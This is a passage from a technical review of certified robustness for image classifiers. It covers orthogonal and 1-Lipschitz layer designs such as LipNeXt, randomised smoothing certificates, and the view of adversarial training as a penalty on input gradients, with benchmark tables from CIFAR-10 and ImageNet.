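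Parseval networks pushed their weights towards orthogonality with a small correction after each training step. Brau and colleagues point out that, with the right step size, this kind of correction is the first few steps of a known algorithm for finding the nearest orthogonal matrix. The resulting weights are only approximately orthogonal, so the Lipschitz constant can exceed one.

Later designs let the optimiser change a free matrix *θ* and compute an orthogonal weight matrix from it. Many start from *A* = *θ* − *θ*ᵀ, which is skew-symmetric: transposing it reverses its sign. The matrix exponential,

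exp(*A*) = *I* + *A* + *A*²/2 + *A*³/6 + …,

is then orthogonal, because its transpose is exp(−*A*), which is also its inverse. In two dimensions *A* contains a single free number *a*, and exp(*A*) is a rotation by *a* radians.

The Cayley transform, (*I* − *A*)(*I* + *A*)⁻¹, replaces the infinite series with one matrix inversion. In two dimensions it gives a rotation by 2 arctan *a*, so no finite *a* produces a half-turn. More generally, the transform cannot produce an orthogonal matrix that has −1 as an eigenvalue (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, 2026). BRONet (2025) uses a third formula, *I* − 2*θ*(*θ*ᵀ*θ*)⁻¹*θ*ᵀ, which reverses every direction spanned by the columns of *θ* and leaves the perpendicular directions unchanged.

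Convolutions are harder to handle because their full matrices are too large to invert. In 2021, Trockman and Kolter solved this by using the Fourier transform, as Szegedy and colleagues had, and applying the Cayley transform to the small matrix at each frequency. BRONet also works on these small matrices, but uses its own formula instead of the Cayley transform. Both designs therefore need a Fourier transform and its inverse in every convolutional layer, even after training.

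Prach and Lampert's almost-orthogonal layers (2022) need neither a series nor an inversion. They divide column *i* of *θ* by the square root of

*D*ᵢ = sum over all columns *j* of | column *i* · column *j* |.

If the columns are perpendicular, *D*ᵢ is the squared length of column *i*, and the rescaled columns are perpendicular with length one. If they overlap, the formula shrinks them enough to keep the matrix's norm at or below one, and sometimes more than necessary. The layer is therefore always 1-Lipschitz but not always orthogonal, although in experiments training brings it close to orthogonal.

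All of these formulas sit inside the network, so training has to evaluate them and differentiate through them at every step. The alternative is to start with an orthogonal matrix and update it in a way that keeps it orthogonal. The orthogonal matrices form a curved surface, or manifold, in the space of all matrices, and an ordinary gradient step would leave it. An update along the manifold works as follows:

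1. Compute the ordinary gradient *G* of the loss with respect to *W*.
2. Subtract the part that points off the manifold. This leaves *g* = *G* − *W*(*W*ᵀ*G* + *G*ᵀ*W*)/2.
3. Replace *W* with *W* exp(−*η* *W*ᵀ*g*), where *η* is the step size.

The matrix *W*ᵀ*g* is skew-symmetric, so its exponential is orthogonal, and the product of two orthogonal matrices is orthogonal again.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reduced the computation enough to make this practical for networks with billions of weights. Large networks train with small steps, so the first few terms of the exponential series are nearly exact. For the smallest updates, LipNeXt stops at *A*²/2, which changes no singular value by more than about two parts in ten million per step. It uses more terms for larger updates. To stop the errors from accumulating, LipNeXt resets each matrix to the nearest orthogonal one after every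 pass through the training data. Every few steps it also returns to an earlier matrix and applies only half of the accumulated updates, which stabilises training. Leaving out either measure lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about one percentage point.

### One block of LipNeXt

Manifold updates work on square matrices, and nobody has found a version that acts directly on convolution filters. Transformers can do without convolutions, but they combine information from different parts of an image through attention, which computes the weights it applies to the input from the input itself. The derivative of such a layer is unbounded, so standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. LipNeXt instead combines information across positions by shifting some channels one position sideways, up or down.

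The input to a block is a grid of positions, each holding a list of *C* channel values. The block processes it in six steps:

1. Add a learned number to each position, the same for all its channels. This tells later layers where in the image they are.
2. Multiply the channel list at every position by an orthogonal *C* × *C* matrix *R*.
3. Shift one-sixteenth of the channels up by one position, and another sixteenth each down, left and right. Values that leave the grid re-enter on the opposite side. The other three-quarters of the channels stay where they are.
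4. Multiply every channel list by *R*ᵀ, which undoes the rotation by *R*.
5. Multiply every channel list by a second orthogonal matrix *M* and add a learned vector *b*.
6. Replace three-quarters of the channel values with their absolute values and leave the others unchanged.

As a formula, with *S* for the shift and *σ* for the last step, the block computes

*σ*( *M* *R*ᵀ *S*( *R*(*X* + *p*) ) + *b* ).

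The block is 1-Lipschitz because none of its steps increases the distance between two inputs. Steps 1 and 5 add the same numbers to both inputs, which leaves the distance unchanged. The orthogonal matrices also preserve it, as does the shift, which only rearranges values. Taking absolute values cannot move the inputs apart, but can bring them closer together if a value is positive in one and negative in the other. A stack of any number of these blocks is therefore also 1-Lipschitz. The block also preserves the length of gradients, because the absolute value has a slope of +1 or −1 everywhere except at zero.

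The matrix *R* lets the shift act on learned combinations of channels instead of a fixed subset. Without the shift, *R* and *R*ᵀ would cancel and each position would be processed on its own. Removing the shift lowered accuracy on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images from 85.0% to 62.2%. Shifting every channel also lowered it, to 79.0%, perhaps because the network then loses information about where features were.

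Hu and colleagues justify the shift with a theorem about convolutions that act on a single channel and wrap around at the edges. According to the theorem, such a convolution preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to +1 or −1, which makes it a shift with a possible change of sign. This is true for the small filters that networks normally use, but not for filters as wide as the image. For example, on a row of three pixels, the filter (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) also preserves every distance.

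The main networks stack 32 blocks. After the last block, LipNeXt computes the L2 norm of each channel's values across all positions, which is also a 1-Lipschitz operation. A final layer turns the results into class scores. The training loss refines Lipschitz-margin training by making the required margin depend on the incorrect class closest to outscoring the correct one.

### The absolute value problem

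An early objection was that networks with bounded layer norms might be unable to represent useful functions. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, showed that the difficulty arises even for the absolute value function. This function has Lipschitz constant one, and a ReLU network can compute it as ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). But under the l-infinity norm, the network's first layer has norm one and its second has norm two, so the product of the norms is twice the true constant.

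No other arrangement of plain ReLU layers does better. The proof follows the network's output along a straight line of inputs and adds the total change in slope to the absolute slopes at the two far ends. For a straight line of slope one, this sum is 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. A linear layer can multiply the sum by at most its norm, and a ReLU cannot increase it, so a network with product bound *k* can reach at most 2*k*. The slope of the absolute value changes from −1 to +1, which gives 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, so *k* must be at least two. The slope of a sine wave never stops changing, so its sum is infinite and no finite product bound is large enough, even though its Lipschitz constant is also one.

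The limitation comes from the networks, since a small Lipschitz constant does not in itself prevent large certified radii. For any finite set of images in which different classes lie more than *c* apart, Huster and colleagues construct a function with Lipschitz constant 2/*c* that classifies every image correctly with a certified radius of *c*/2. They found that 95% of CIFAR-10 images are at least 4.58 in l2 distance from the nearest image of another class, which would allow a radius of 2.29. However, their function would probably do badly on new images.

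Huster and colleagues extend their limit to l2 in one line, using an inequality between matrix norms that is not true of all matrices. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2019) studied a related limit, which Brau and colleagues summarise: norm-bounded ReLU layers cannot represent the absolute value while preserving the length of the gradient. Their remedy was to sort. The simplest sorting activation, MinMax, takes two values and outputs the larger one first. It only rearranges numbers, so it preserves length. It also yields the absolute value with a tight l2 bound:

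1. Multiply *x* by 1/√2 and by −1/√2. This layer has norm one.
2. Sort the two results, which gives |*x*|/√2 and −|*x*|/√2.
3. Multiply the first by 1/√2 and the second by −1/√2, and add them. This layer also has norm one, and the output is |*x*|.

LipNeXt's activation is closely related to MinMax. When it takes absolute values of half the channels, adding a suitable rotation before it and the reverse rotation after it gives MinMax. Taking absolute values of three-quarters of the channels gave slightly higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, 73.2% against 72.7% for MinMax.

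Anil and colleagues also proved that norm-bounded networks with sorting activations can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function. Their proof is for l-infinity distances, however, and Brau and colleagues caution that it does not immediately carry over to l2. Residual networks with ReLUs can also avoid the objection to ReLUs, since the layer *x* − 2 ReLU(*x*) equals −|*x*|. In 2025, Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb proved that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLUs can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. The question is open for functions with several outputs, such as a list of class scores.

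### What the size of the constant changes

Any classifier with a finite Lipschitz constant can be given a constant of at most one by dividing all its scores by the same number. This changes neither its decisions, which depend only on which score is highest, nor its certified radii. A limit of one is more restrictive when a network has to match a function's values. *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness* (Liang and Huang, 2021) gives the example of fitting 1/*x* between 0.5 and 1, where the slope reaches −4, so no 1-Lipschitz function can match it.

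The choice of constant does affect training, because the cross-entropy loss depends on the absolute size of the margins. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, trained the same network design on CIFAR-10 with different limits on the constant. The table gives percentages of test images, with l2 radii.

| Limit on the constant | Correct, unperturbed | Certified at 0.14 | Correct under AutoAttack at 0.5 |
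|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1 | 55.9 | 47.5 |
| 4 | 78.2 | 62.1 | 51.8 |
| 16 | 85.5 | 47.2 | 46.1 |
| 32 | 86.7 | 30.8 | 41.9 |
| 128 | 88.6 | 0.8 | 32.8 |

With a limit of 128, a margin that is tiny relative to the constant is enough for a low loss, so training does little to widen it. With a limit of one, even correctly classified images keep a high loss, and the network's average confidence is 23 percentage points below its accuracy. That network is worse than the one with a limit of four in all three columns, so the tightest limit does not produce the most robust network. Designers who fix the constant at one get the same control by dividing the scores by a "temperature" inside the loss. A temperature of 1/32 has the same effect as a limit of 32.

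Chiron and colleagues propose a method that chooses the limit automatically. After each pass through the training data, it measures whether the network is over-confident or under-confident on held-out images, and tightens or loosens the limit accordingly. On CIFAR-10 the limit settled near 35, with 86.6% accuracy on unperturbed images but only 34.5% certified accuracy. Choosing the limit for good calibration is therefore a poor approach when the main goal is large certified radii. Requiring an extra margin in the loss raised certified accuracy to 63.1% but lowered accuracy on unperturbed images to 76.9%.

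In the last row of the table, the network with a limit of 128 has almost no images certified at 0.14, yet it classifies a third of the images correctly under an attack more than three times as large. Unless AutoAttack misses a great many adversarial examples, that network is much more robust than its certificates prove.

### Large norms in robust networks

Liang and Huang mainly objected to the belief that large layer norms make a network fragile. They proved that a network can have a Lipschitz constant of zero even when the norms of all its layers are arbitrarily large. A simple example is a chain of three weights, *c*, −*c* and *c*, with *c* positive and ReLUs in between. The first ReLU's output is never negative, so the second always receives zero or a negative number and outputs zero, however large *c* is.

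They also proved that a network can be perfectly robust and still have an arbitrarily large global Lipschitz constant, if images of different classes lie more than twice the perturbation budget apart. This is because the network's output may change abruptly in regions far from any image. Hein and Andriushchenko objected to global constants for the same reason.

Their experiments support this. They trained four network designs on CIFAR-10 with several penalties on weights or layer norms, then tested them using AutoAttack with a small l-infinity budget of 1/255. An 18-layer residual network without a penalty classified 37.0% of images correctly under attack. The strongest penalty on l-infinity layer norms reduced this to 20.0%, while a moderate limit on the singular values raised it to 43.2%. At a budget of 4/255, robust accuracy was practically zero under every penalty. Adversarially trained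 networks were far more robust, even though their layer norms were similar to or larger than those of ordinary networks.

This is good evidence that small layer norms are not necessary for robustness, and that shrinking them does not reliably produce it. It does not weaken the certificates, which require only that a small product of norms and a large margin together be sufficient for robustness. Most of the penalties that Liang and Huang tested did nothing to enlarge the margin, and they deliberately left networks with orthogonal layers and sorting activations out of this comparison. They separately attacked one published network of that kind, which scored 8.4% at an l-infinity budget of 8/255, against 59.5% for the best adversarial training of the time. However, that budget allows l2 perturbations of up to 1.74, more than three times the distance that certificates for such networks usually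 cover.

### Certified accuracy from 2021 to 2026

The usual l2 radius for comparing 1-Lipschitz networks is 36/255, or about 0.14. The table gives CIFAR-10 results that Hu and colleagues compiled or measured. "Generated images" are extra training images from a diffusion model.

| Network | Weights | Generated images | Correct, unperturbed (%) | Certified at 36/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley layers (2021) | 21 million | no | 74.6 | 61.4 |
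| Almost-orthogonal layers (2022) | 136 million | no | 71.6 | 64.0 |
| BRONet (2025) | 68 million | no | 81.6 | 70.6 |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 64 million | no | 81.5 | 71.2 |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 256 million | no | 85.0 | 73.2 |
| Cayley layers in a later network | 68 million | yes | 86.7 | 77.7 |
| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 |

Certified accuracy rose by 20 percentage points between the first row and the last, but most of the gain did not come from LipNeXt's new layers. Cayley layers reach 77.7% in a larger, more recent network trained with generated images. Seven kinds of layer trained with generated images all scored between 76.4% and 78.3%, so the method of enforcing the constraint makes little difference. The training data matters more, and Brau and colleagues cite a measurement by Prach and Lampert in which doubling the CIFAR-10 training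 set added about five points of certified accuracy.

LipNeXt's lead also shrinks at larger radii. At 108/255, or 0.42, its largest network certifies 55.8% of the images, and BRONet with generated images certifies 54.5%. Without generated images, the almost-orthogonal layers certify more images than LipNeXt at that radius (49.0% against 45.9%), but their accuracy on unperturbed images is about ten percentage points lower.

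Network size matters more on ImageNet. A LipNeXt network with two billion weights certifies 41.2% of images at radius 36/255 and classifies 57.0% of unperturbed images correctly. BRONet, which has 86 million weights and was trained with generated images, certifies 40.7% and classifies 52.3% correctly. At radius 1, a separately trained LipNeXt of the same size certifies 22.4%, with 41.0% accuracy on unperturbed images. The best earlier certified accuracy in that comparison was 14.2%. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, quadrupling the width of the layers raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, but quadrupling the number of blocks from 32 to 128 added less than one percentage point. As of late 2026, LipNeXt's results appear to be the highest for 1-Lipschitz networks at these radii.

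These certificates are proved for exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) found counterexamples to the certificates of a formally verified program. An attacker who controls the network's weights can make the program issue false certificates for ordinary test images at standard perturbation sizes. Murray's remedy is to calculate separately how much rounding can change the scores anywhere within the radius, and to allow for that in the certificate. Brau and colleagues raise a related concern that LipNeXt is trained with low-precision numbers, so its Lipschitz constant of one depends on the arithmetic of the whole process.

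### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing leaves the network's layers alone and changes how it reaches a decision. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation *σ* to many copies of the image, runs an ordinary classifier on each, and returns the most frequent answer. Let *p*_A be the probability that a noisy copy receives the winning class and *p*_B the probability for the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that no l2 perturbation smaller than

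(*σ*/2) × ( Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B) )

can change the smoothed answer. Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

This is another Lipschitz certificate. Moving the image by a distance *r* moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by *r*. The probability of a class changes fastest when the ordinary classifier assigns that class to everything on one side of a flat boundary and the cloud moves perpendicular to that boundary. The probability is then Φ(*t*/*σ*), where *t* is the distance from the image to the boundary, so Φ⁻¹ of the probability changes by exactly *r*/*σ*. As Brau and colleagues explain, Φ⁻¹ of each class probability therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/*σ* for any ordinary classifier. The winner's value can fall by at most *r*/*σ* while the runner-up's rises by at most the same amount, which gives the formula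 above.

With *σ* at 0.5, the certified radius is 0.64 when the winning class gets 90% of the votes and the runner-up gets 10%. The radius is 1.16 when the split is 99% to 1%. More noise permits larger radii but makes the images harder to classify.

Nobody can calculate the probabilities exactly, so the certificate relies on sampling. A typical procedure classifies 10,000 noisy copies and allows a 0.1% risk that the certificate is wrong. Even if all the copies receive the same class, the lower bound on *p*_A is only 0.9993, which limits the radius to 3.2 × *σ*. Ten times as many copies would raise the limit to just 3.8 × *σ*.

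Many implementations assume the worst-case value of *p*_B, 1 − *p*_A, instead of estimating it. The certified radius is then zero whenever the winning class has half of the votes or fewer. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, note that estimating both probabilities avoids this but requires dividing the permitted risk among all the classes. ImageNet has a thousand classes, so a risk of 0.1% becomes 0.0001% per class, and the estimates have to be very cautious. Their method treats the unlikely classes as one group, which divides the risk into fewer parts.

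The formula holds for any classifier, but the radius is large only if the classifier classifies noisy images well. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that certified accuracy drops sharply when the underlying network was trained only on clean images. One solution is to train on noisy images. Another is to remove the noise with a diffusion model before classification, which allows a pretrained classifier to be used.

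The denoised images still contain errors, which can mislead the classifier. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) search for noise that makes the denoised images especially misleading and train the classifier on those images. On ImageNet, this gave a certified accuracy of 64% at radius 1, compared with 59% when training on randomly chosen noise.

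### The two routes at equal radius

Smoothing does far better than Lipschitz networks on ImageNet. At radius 1, Hedayatnia and colleagues certify 64% of images and reach 79% accuracy on unperturbed ones, while LipNeXt certifies 22.4% and reaches 41.0%. Hedayatnia's team tested only 100 images, so their figures are uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, but the gap in certified accuracy is about four times as large. Much of the advantage probably comes from using a strong pretrained classifier and a diffusion model, which smoothing can do because it places no Lipschitz limit on either.

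Results on CIFAR-10 are more mixed. Published results use different radii, but they can still be compared because certified accuracy cannot rise as the radius grows. The LipNeXt figures below are for its largest network, trained with generated images.

| l2 radius | LipNeXt (%) | Smoothing by Hedayatnia and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unperturbed) | 92.7 | 75.2 |
| 0.14 | 81.7 | |
| 0.25 | | 69.6 |
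| 0.28 | 68.6 | |
| 0.42 | 55.8 | |
| 0.50 | | 62.8 |
| 1.00 | | 46.6 |

At a radius of 0.14, LipNeXt must certify more images than the smoothed classifier, which gets only 75.2% right even without a perturbation. At 0.5, the smoothed classifier leads by at least seven percentage points, so the lead changes between these radii. Other smoothing methods do better at small radii. One that trains on adversarial examples certifies 74.9% of images at 0.25.

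LipNeXt's certificate takes one forward pass and can be wrong only through rounding error. The smoothing certificate takes about 10,000 passes through a diffusion model and a classifier, and it applies only to the slow smoothed classifier, not to the network inside it. Hu and colleagues argue that even a 0.1% risk of a false certificate is unacceptable where security is critical.

Some researchers now derive certificates from the structure of the data. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) passes images through a pretrained encoder and describes each class by an ellipsoid in the encoder's output space. A closed formula gives a certified radius from the distances to the ellipsoids, and a local Lipschitz bound on the encoder converts it to a radius in pixel space. The paper reports certified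 accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet that matches or exceeds that of earlier methods.

All these results are for l2 perturbations, and l-infinity guarantees remain much weaker. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) attributes state-of-the-art l-infinity certificates to a conversion from the l2 guarantees of Gaussian smoothing. The conversion divides the l2 radius by the square root of the number of pixel values, or about 55 for CIFAR-10. An l2 radius of 36/255 therefore guarantees robustness only to changes of up to 0.65 brightness steps in every value, less than a twelfth of the usual eight.

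## Adversarial training as a penalty on input gradients

A 1-Lipschitz network has short gradients because its designers constrain every layer. Adversarial training also shortens loss gradients, but without constraining any layer. According to the penalty account, this happens because minimising the worst-case loss under a small perturbation budget also penalises the gradient's length.

### The first-order derivation

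*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) sets out the argument. Let *L*(*x*) be the loss at an image *x*, *g* its gradient with respect to the pixels, and *ε* the maximum size of the perturbation.

1. Close to the image, the loss is nearly linear, so *L*(*x* + *δ*) ≈ *L*(*x*) + *g* · *δ*.
2. The attacker cannot change *L*(*x*) and only has to make *g* · *δ* as large as possible.
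3. By the definition of the dual norm, the largest value of *g* · *δ* for a perturbation of size *ε* is *ε* times the dual norm of *g*.

The worst-case loss is therefore

max over ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε* of *L*(*x* + *δ*) ≈ *L*(*x*) + *ε* ‖*g*‖\*,

where ‖*g*‖\* is the sum of the absolute derivatives for l-infinity perturbations and the ordinary length for l2 perturbations. Averaged over the training images, the left-hand side is the objective of adversarial training. The right-hand side is the objective of ordinary training with gradient-norm regularisation of strength *ε*.

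This derivation does not depend on the architecture or the attacker's search method. It requires only that the gradient stay nearly constant across the perturbation budget, which means the curvature must be limited.

Random noise in place of the attack would add no first-order penalty, because *g* · *δ* would average to zero.

### Logistic regression, where no approximation is needed

For a linear classifier with two classes, the worst-case loss has an exact formula. Let *w* be the list of weights and *y* the correct class, written as +1 or −1. The margin is *m* = *y* (*w* · *x*), and the logistic loss is ln(1 + e^(−*m*)), which falls as the margin grows. The attacker therefore just has to make the margin as small as possible. With an l-infinity budget *c*, the most that any perturbation can take away is *c* times the l1 norm of *w*. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with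 Large Step Sizes*, write the resulting loss as

ln(1 + exp(−*m* + *c* ‖*w*‖₁)).

Since *w* is the gradient of the score, this is the same dual norm as before. Here it appears inside the loss, whereas the first-order formula adds it to the loss.

The margin of the linear score with 3,072 weights of ±0.01 falls by 0.96 at a budget of 8/255. The table shows how that drop changes the loss at four initial margins.

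| Margin | Loss | Worst-case loss | Actual rise | First-order estimate of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.127 | 3.010 | 0.884 | 0.846 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 1.284 | 0.591 | 0.480 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.303 | 0.176 | 0.114 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0174 | 0.0107 | 0.0064 |

At a margin of 2, the attack raises the loss from 0.127 to 0.303, but the first-order estimate is only 0.241. The estimate applies the steepness of the loss at the starting point, 0.119, to the whole shift. The steepness actually increases as the margin shrinks, reaching 0.261 at a margin of 1.04, where the attack ends. Because the logistic loss is convex, the estimate is too low at every margin for a linear classifier.

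The fourth column shows how the penalty varies between images. An ordinary l1 penalty on the weights would add the same amount for every image. Adversarial training puts the same norm inside the loss, where it adds almost its full 0.96 for an image that the classifier gets badly wrong, but about 0.01 for an image with a margin of 5. The pressure to shrink the weights therefore comes mainly from images with small or negative margins, and it weakens as the classifier becomes more confident.

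When a classifier is judged only by whether each answer is right, the gradient of the loss is zero almost everywhere, so the first-order formula gives no penalty. *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation* (2026) builds on a proof that two-class adversarial training still amounts to regularisation in this setting. The penalty is a kind of length of the decision boundary, which roughly measures how much of the data lies close enough to the boundary for an attack to reach it.

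### The robust max-margin direction

Suppose that some linear classifier gets every training image right even after the worst perturbation. The adversarial loss can then come arbitrarily close to zero but never reach it, so gradient descent keeps enlarging the weights for ever. Their direction, *w* divided by its length, does settle down. Feng and Paudice prove that it converges to the robust max-margin direction, which is the unit vector *w* that maximises

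min over the training images of [ *y* (*w* · *x*) − *c* ‖*w*‖₁ ].

Adversarial training tends to the direction with the largest margin left after the attack, while ordinary training under the same conditions tends to the direction with the largest margin before any attack. The new proof of the adversarial result covers every constant step size, whereas earlier work from 2020 covered only step sizes exponentially small in the square root of the number of pixels.

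Feng and Paudice use a data set of two two-pixel images to show that their estimate of the convergence speed is tight. The same data show how the weight directions from ordinary and adversarial training differ. The images are (½, ¼) and (½, ½), both in the positive class, and the attack budget is ¼. Ordinary training tends towards weights in the ratio 2 to 1, while adversarial training tends towards (1, 0), which ignores the second pixel. The attacker can reduce that pixel to zero in the first image, so putting weight on it adds nothing to that image's score under attack. The l-infinity distance from the decision boundary to the nearest image is 0.42 for the ordinary direction and 0.5 for the adversarial one.

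The direction converges slowly. After *t* steps, its error is on the order of ln ln *t* / ln *t*, a ratio that is still 0.19 after a million steps.

In this example, adversarial training makes the score gradient longer, contrary to a simple reading of the penalty account. The score gradient is the weight vector, which grows without limit during training. The loss gradient still shrinks towards zero, because the classifier becomes ever more certain of the right answers. Adversarial training here improves the margin relative to the l1 norm of the weights, which determines robustness.

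### From double backpropagation to a defence

The idea of penalising input gradients predates the discovery of adversarial examples in deep networks by two decades. In *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation*, Drucker and Le Cun (1992) wanted networks to do better on new data. They reasoned that a small change in an input should not change the output, so they added a term to the training loss that depends on the derivatives of the network with respect to its inputs. The method is called double backpropagation because it uses two backward passes. The first computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, and the second goes back through the first to compute how the weights affect that gradient's length.

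Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tested the method as a defence. They minimised

cross-entropy + *λ* × (l2 length of the cross-entropy's input gradient)²

on MNIST, on greyscale house numbers from SVHN, and on notMNIST, a set of letters in many typefaces. They compared these networks with ordinary ones and with networks that had seen fast-gradient-sign examples of size 0.3 in training. Against adversarial examples made for other networks, adversarial training was sometimes slightly better up to that size, and the gradient penalty was generally better beyond it. The penalty roughly doubled the training time per batch, while adversarial training tripled it.

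These tests were weak by later standards. Most used a single gradient step, and the regularised networks were much less robust to examples made specifically for them. Ross and Doshi-Velez also ran attacks that kept changing an image until the network gave a chosen wrong answer, then asked eleven people what the resulting images looked like. On MNIST, people chose the attacker's digit as the most plausible label for 16.4% of the images made to fool the regularised network and 2.0% of those made to fool the ordinary one. The sample is small, but the result suggests that an attacker had to alter the digit more visibly to fool the regularised network.

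In one measurement, the adversarially trained networks had loss gradients about as long as those of ordinary networks, which counts against the penalty account. The size of the attack may explain this. A step of 0.3 is nearly a third of the brightness range on MNIST, and the gradient at the starting point is a poor guide to the loss that far away. A network can then learn to resist that particular step without having a short gradient anywhere. The derivation implies shorter gradients only for small attack budgets, or for attacks that follow the loss surface as it curves.

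### Testing the equivalence

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues connected the old gradient penalty to adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues' original method averages the loss on each image with the loss on its adversarial version. To first order, that average is the ordinary loss plus *ε*/2 times the dual norm of the input gradient.

Double backpropagation uses the square of the l2 norm. *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (Finlay and Oberman, 2019) shows that the square also corresponds to an attacker, one whose perturbations are penalized more as they grow instead of being limited to a fixed size. Suppose the attacker gains *r* ‖*g*‖\* from a perturbation of size *r*, where ‖*g*‖\* is the dual norm of the gradient, and incurs a penalty of *r*²/(2*s*). The net gain is largest at *r* = *s* ‖*g*‖\*, where it equals (*s*/2) ‖*g*‖\*².

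To see whether the equivalence holds in practice, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained many copies of one convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Some had a penalty on the l1 or l2 norm of the gradient, some trained on one-step attacks, and some on seven-step PGD. The strength of each method varied from copy to copy. Three results support the first-order account:

- At matching strengths, networks trained with a gradient penalty and networks trained on the corresponding attack had nearly the same average gradient norm, accuracy and vulnerability.
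- The average gradient norm predicted a network's vulnerability almost perfectly, whichever method had produced the network.
- Even multi-step PGD training gave the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability as the gradient penalties.

The Cross-Lipschitz penalty of Hein and Andriushchenko did worse at high strengths. The choice between the l1 and l2 norms in the penalty made no difference, because the two norms were almost exactly proportional across all the networks. One would expect this proportionality if the derivatives at different pixels behaved like independent random numbers of similar size.

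This is the best evidence that adversarial training works as a gradient penalty, but the test attacks changed each pixel by at most 0.5% of its range, about a sixth of the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. The experiment therefore confirms the approximation only for small perturbations, where it was most likely to be accurate.

Training minimises the gradient at the training images, but the derivation does not show whether the gradient is also small at the test images, which an attacker targets. In further experiments on image size, the average gradient norm fell on the training set during training but rose on the test set. Training for longer added a few points of accuracy but made the networks considerably more vulnerable, so stopping early worked as a mild defence.

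### Vulnerability and the number of pixels

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues then attributed the large input gradients of ordinary networks to how engineers set the initial weights.

Consider a single unit connected to all *d* pixel values. Standard initialisation draws its weights at random with variance 1/*d*, so that the unit's output has the same spread however many inputs it has. A typical weight then has a size of about 1/√*d*. If every pixel changes by *ε* in the worst direction, the *d* contributions add up to about

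*ε* × *d* × 1/√*d* = *ε* √*d*.

To keep the effect constant as the number of input values, *d*, grows, the weights would have to shrink like 1/*d*. But then the signal from an ordinary image would fade as it passed through a deep network, and training would fail. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so the same change per pixel should have seven times the effect, since the effect grows with the square root of *d*. Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted growth in proportion to *d*, which would give 49 times the effect, because they had not accounted for the weights getting smaller as *d* grows.

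The theorem extends this to fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks of any depth. More layers create more paths from a pixel to a score, but the initial weights along each path are smaller by a matching amount. As a result, the l2 norm of a score's gradient does not depend on the number of pixels *d*, and its l1 norm grows like √*d*. The proof assumes that the weights are independent with mean zero and the standard variance, and that each ReLU switches off half of its inputs regardless of the weights. Training breaks these assumptions, and the theorem does not cover residual networks.

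For trained networks, the evidence is experimental. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, which adds no information. They trained networks at each size, all with the same number of weights. Accuracy did not change with image size, but the l1 norm of the loss gradient grew in proportion to √*d*, and vulnerability grew with it. Stronger PGD training reduced this growth, which disappeared at the point where accuracy began to fall.

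Other researchers looked for the cause in the data. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proves that, for certain kinds of data, every possible classifier has limited robustness, with limits that depend on the number of dimensions and the distribution of the images. It also constructs a class of images for which dimension and robustness have no fundamental link, and concludes that the distribution matters most. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues reply that such limits require data spread fairly evenly over many dimensions, whereas neighbouring pixels in real images become more alike as resolution rises. They attribute the vulnerability to the networks, because higher resolution should help a classifier.

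The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because one is about what any classifier could achieve and the other is about what trained networks do. Later experiments on trained networks mostly support a dependence on image size, though not the exact square root. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) found that robustness generally fell as MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 images grew, but that for most attacks it was also poor when the images were very small. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) used image sets designed to isolate the effect of resolution. As images grew from 64 to 400 pixels a side, the average squared change per pixel that an attack needed fell by a factor of 15 on one set and about 6 on another. Vulnerability therefore rose more slowly than the theory of untrained networks implies, since the square-root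 law predicts a factor of 39 if the margins stay the same. The same paper finds that each class of real images is too tightly concentrated for the impossibility results to apply, which favours the view that the networks cause the vulnerability.

### Attacks as a search for the steepest direction

A loss gradient describes only changes in the loss, but a perturbation can move a classifier's many scores in different directions at once. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) connects adversarial training to the direction in which the scores change fastest.

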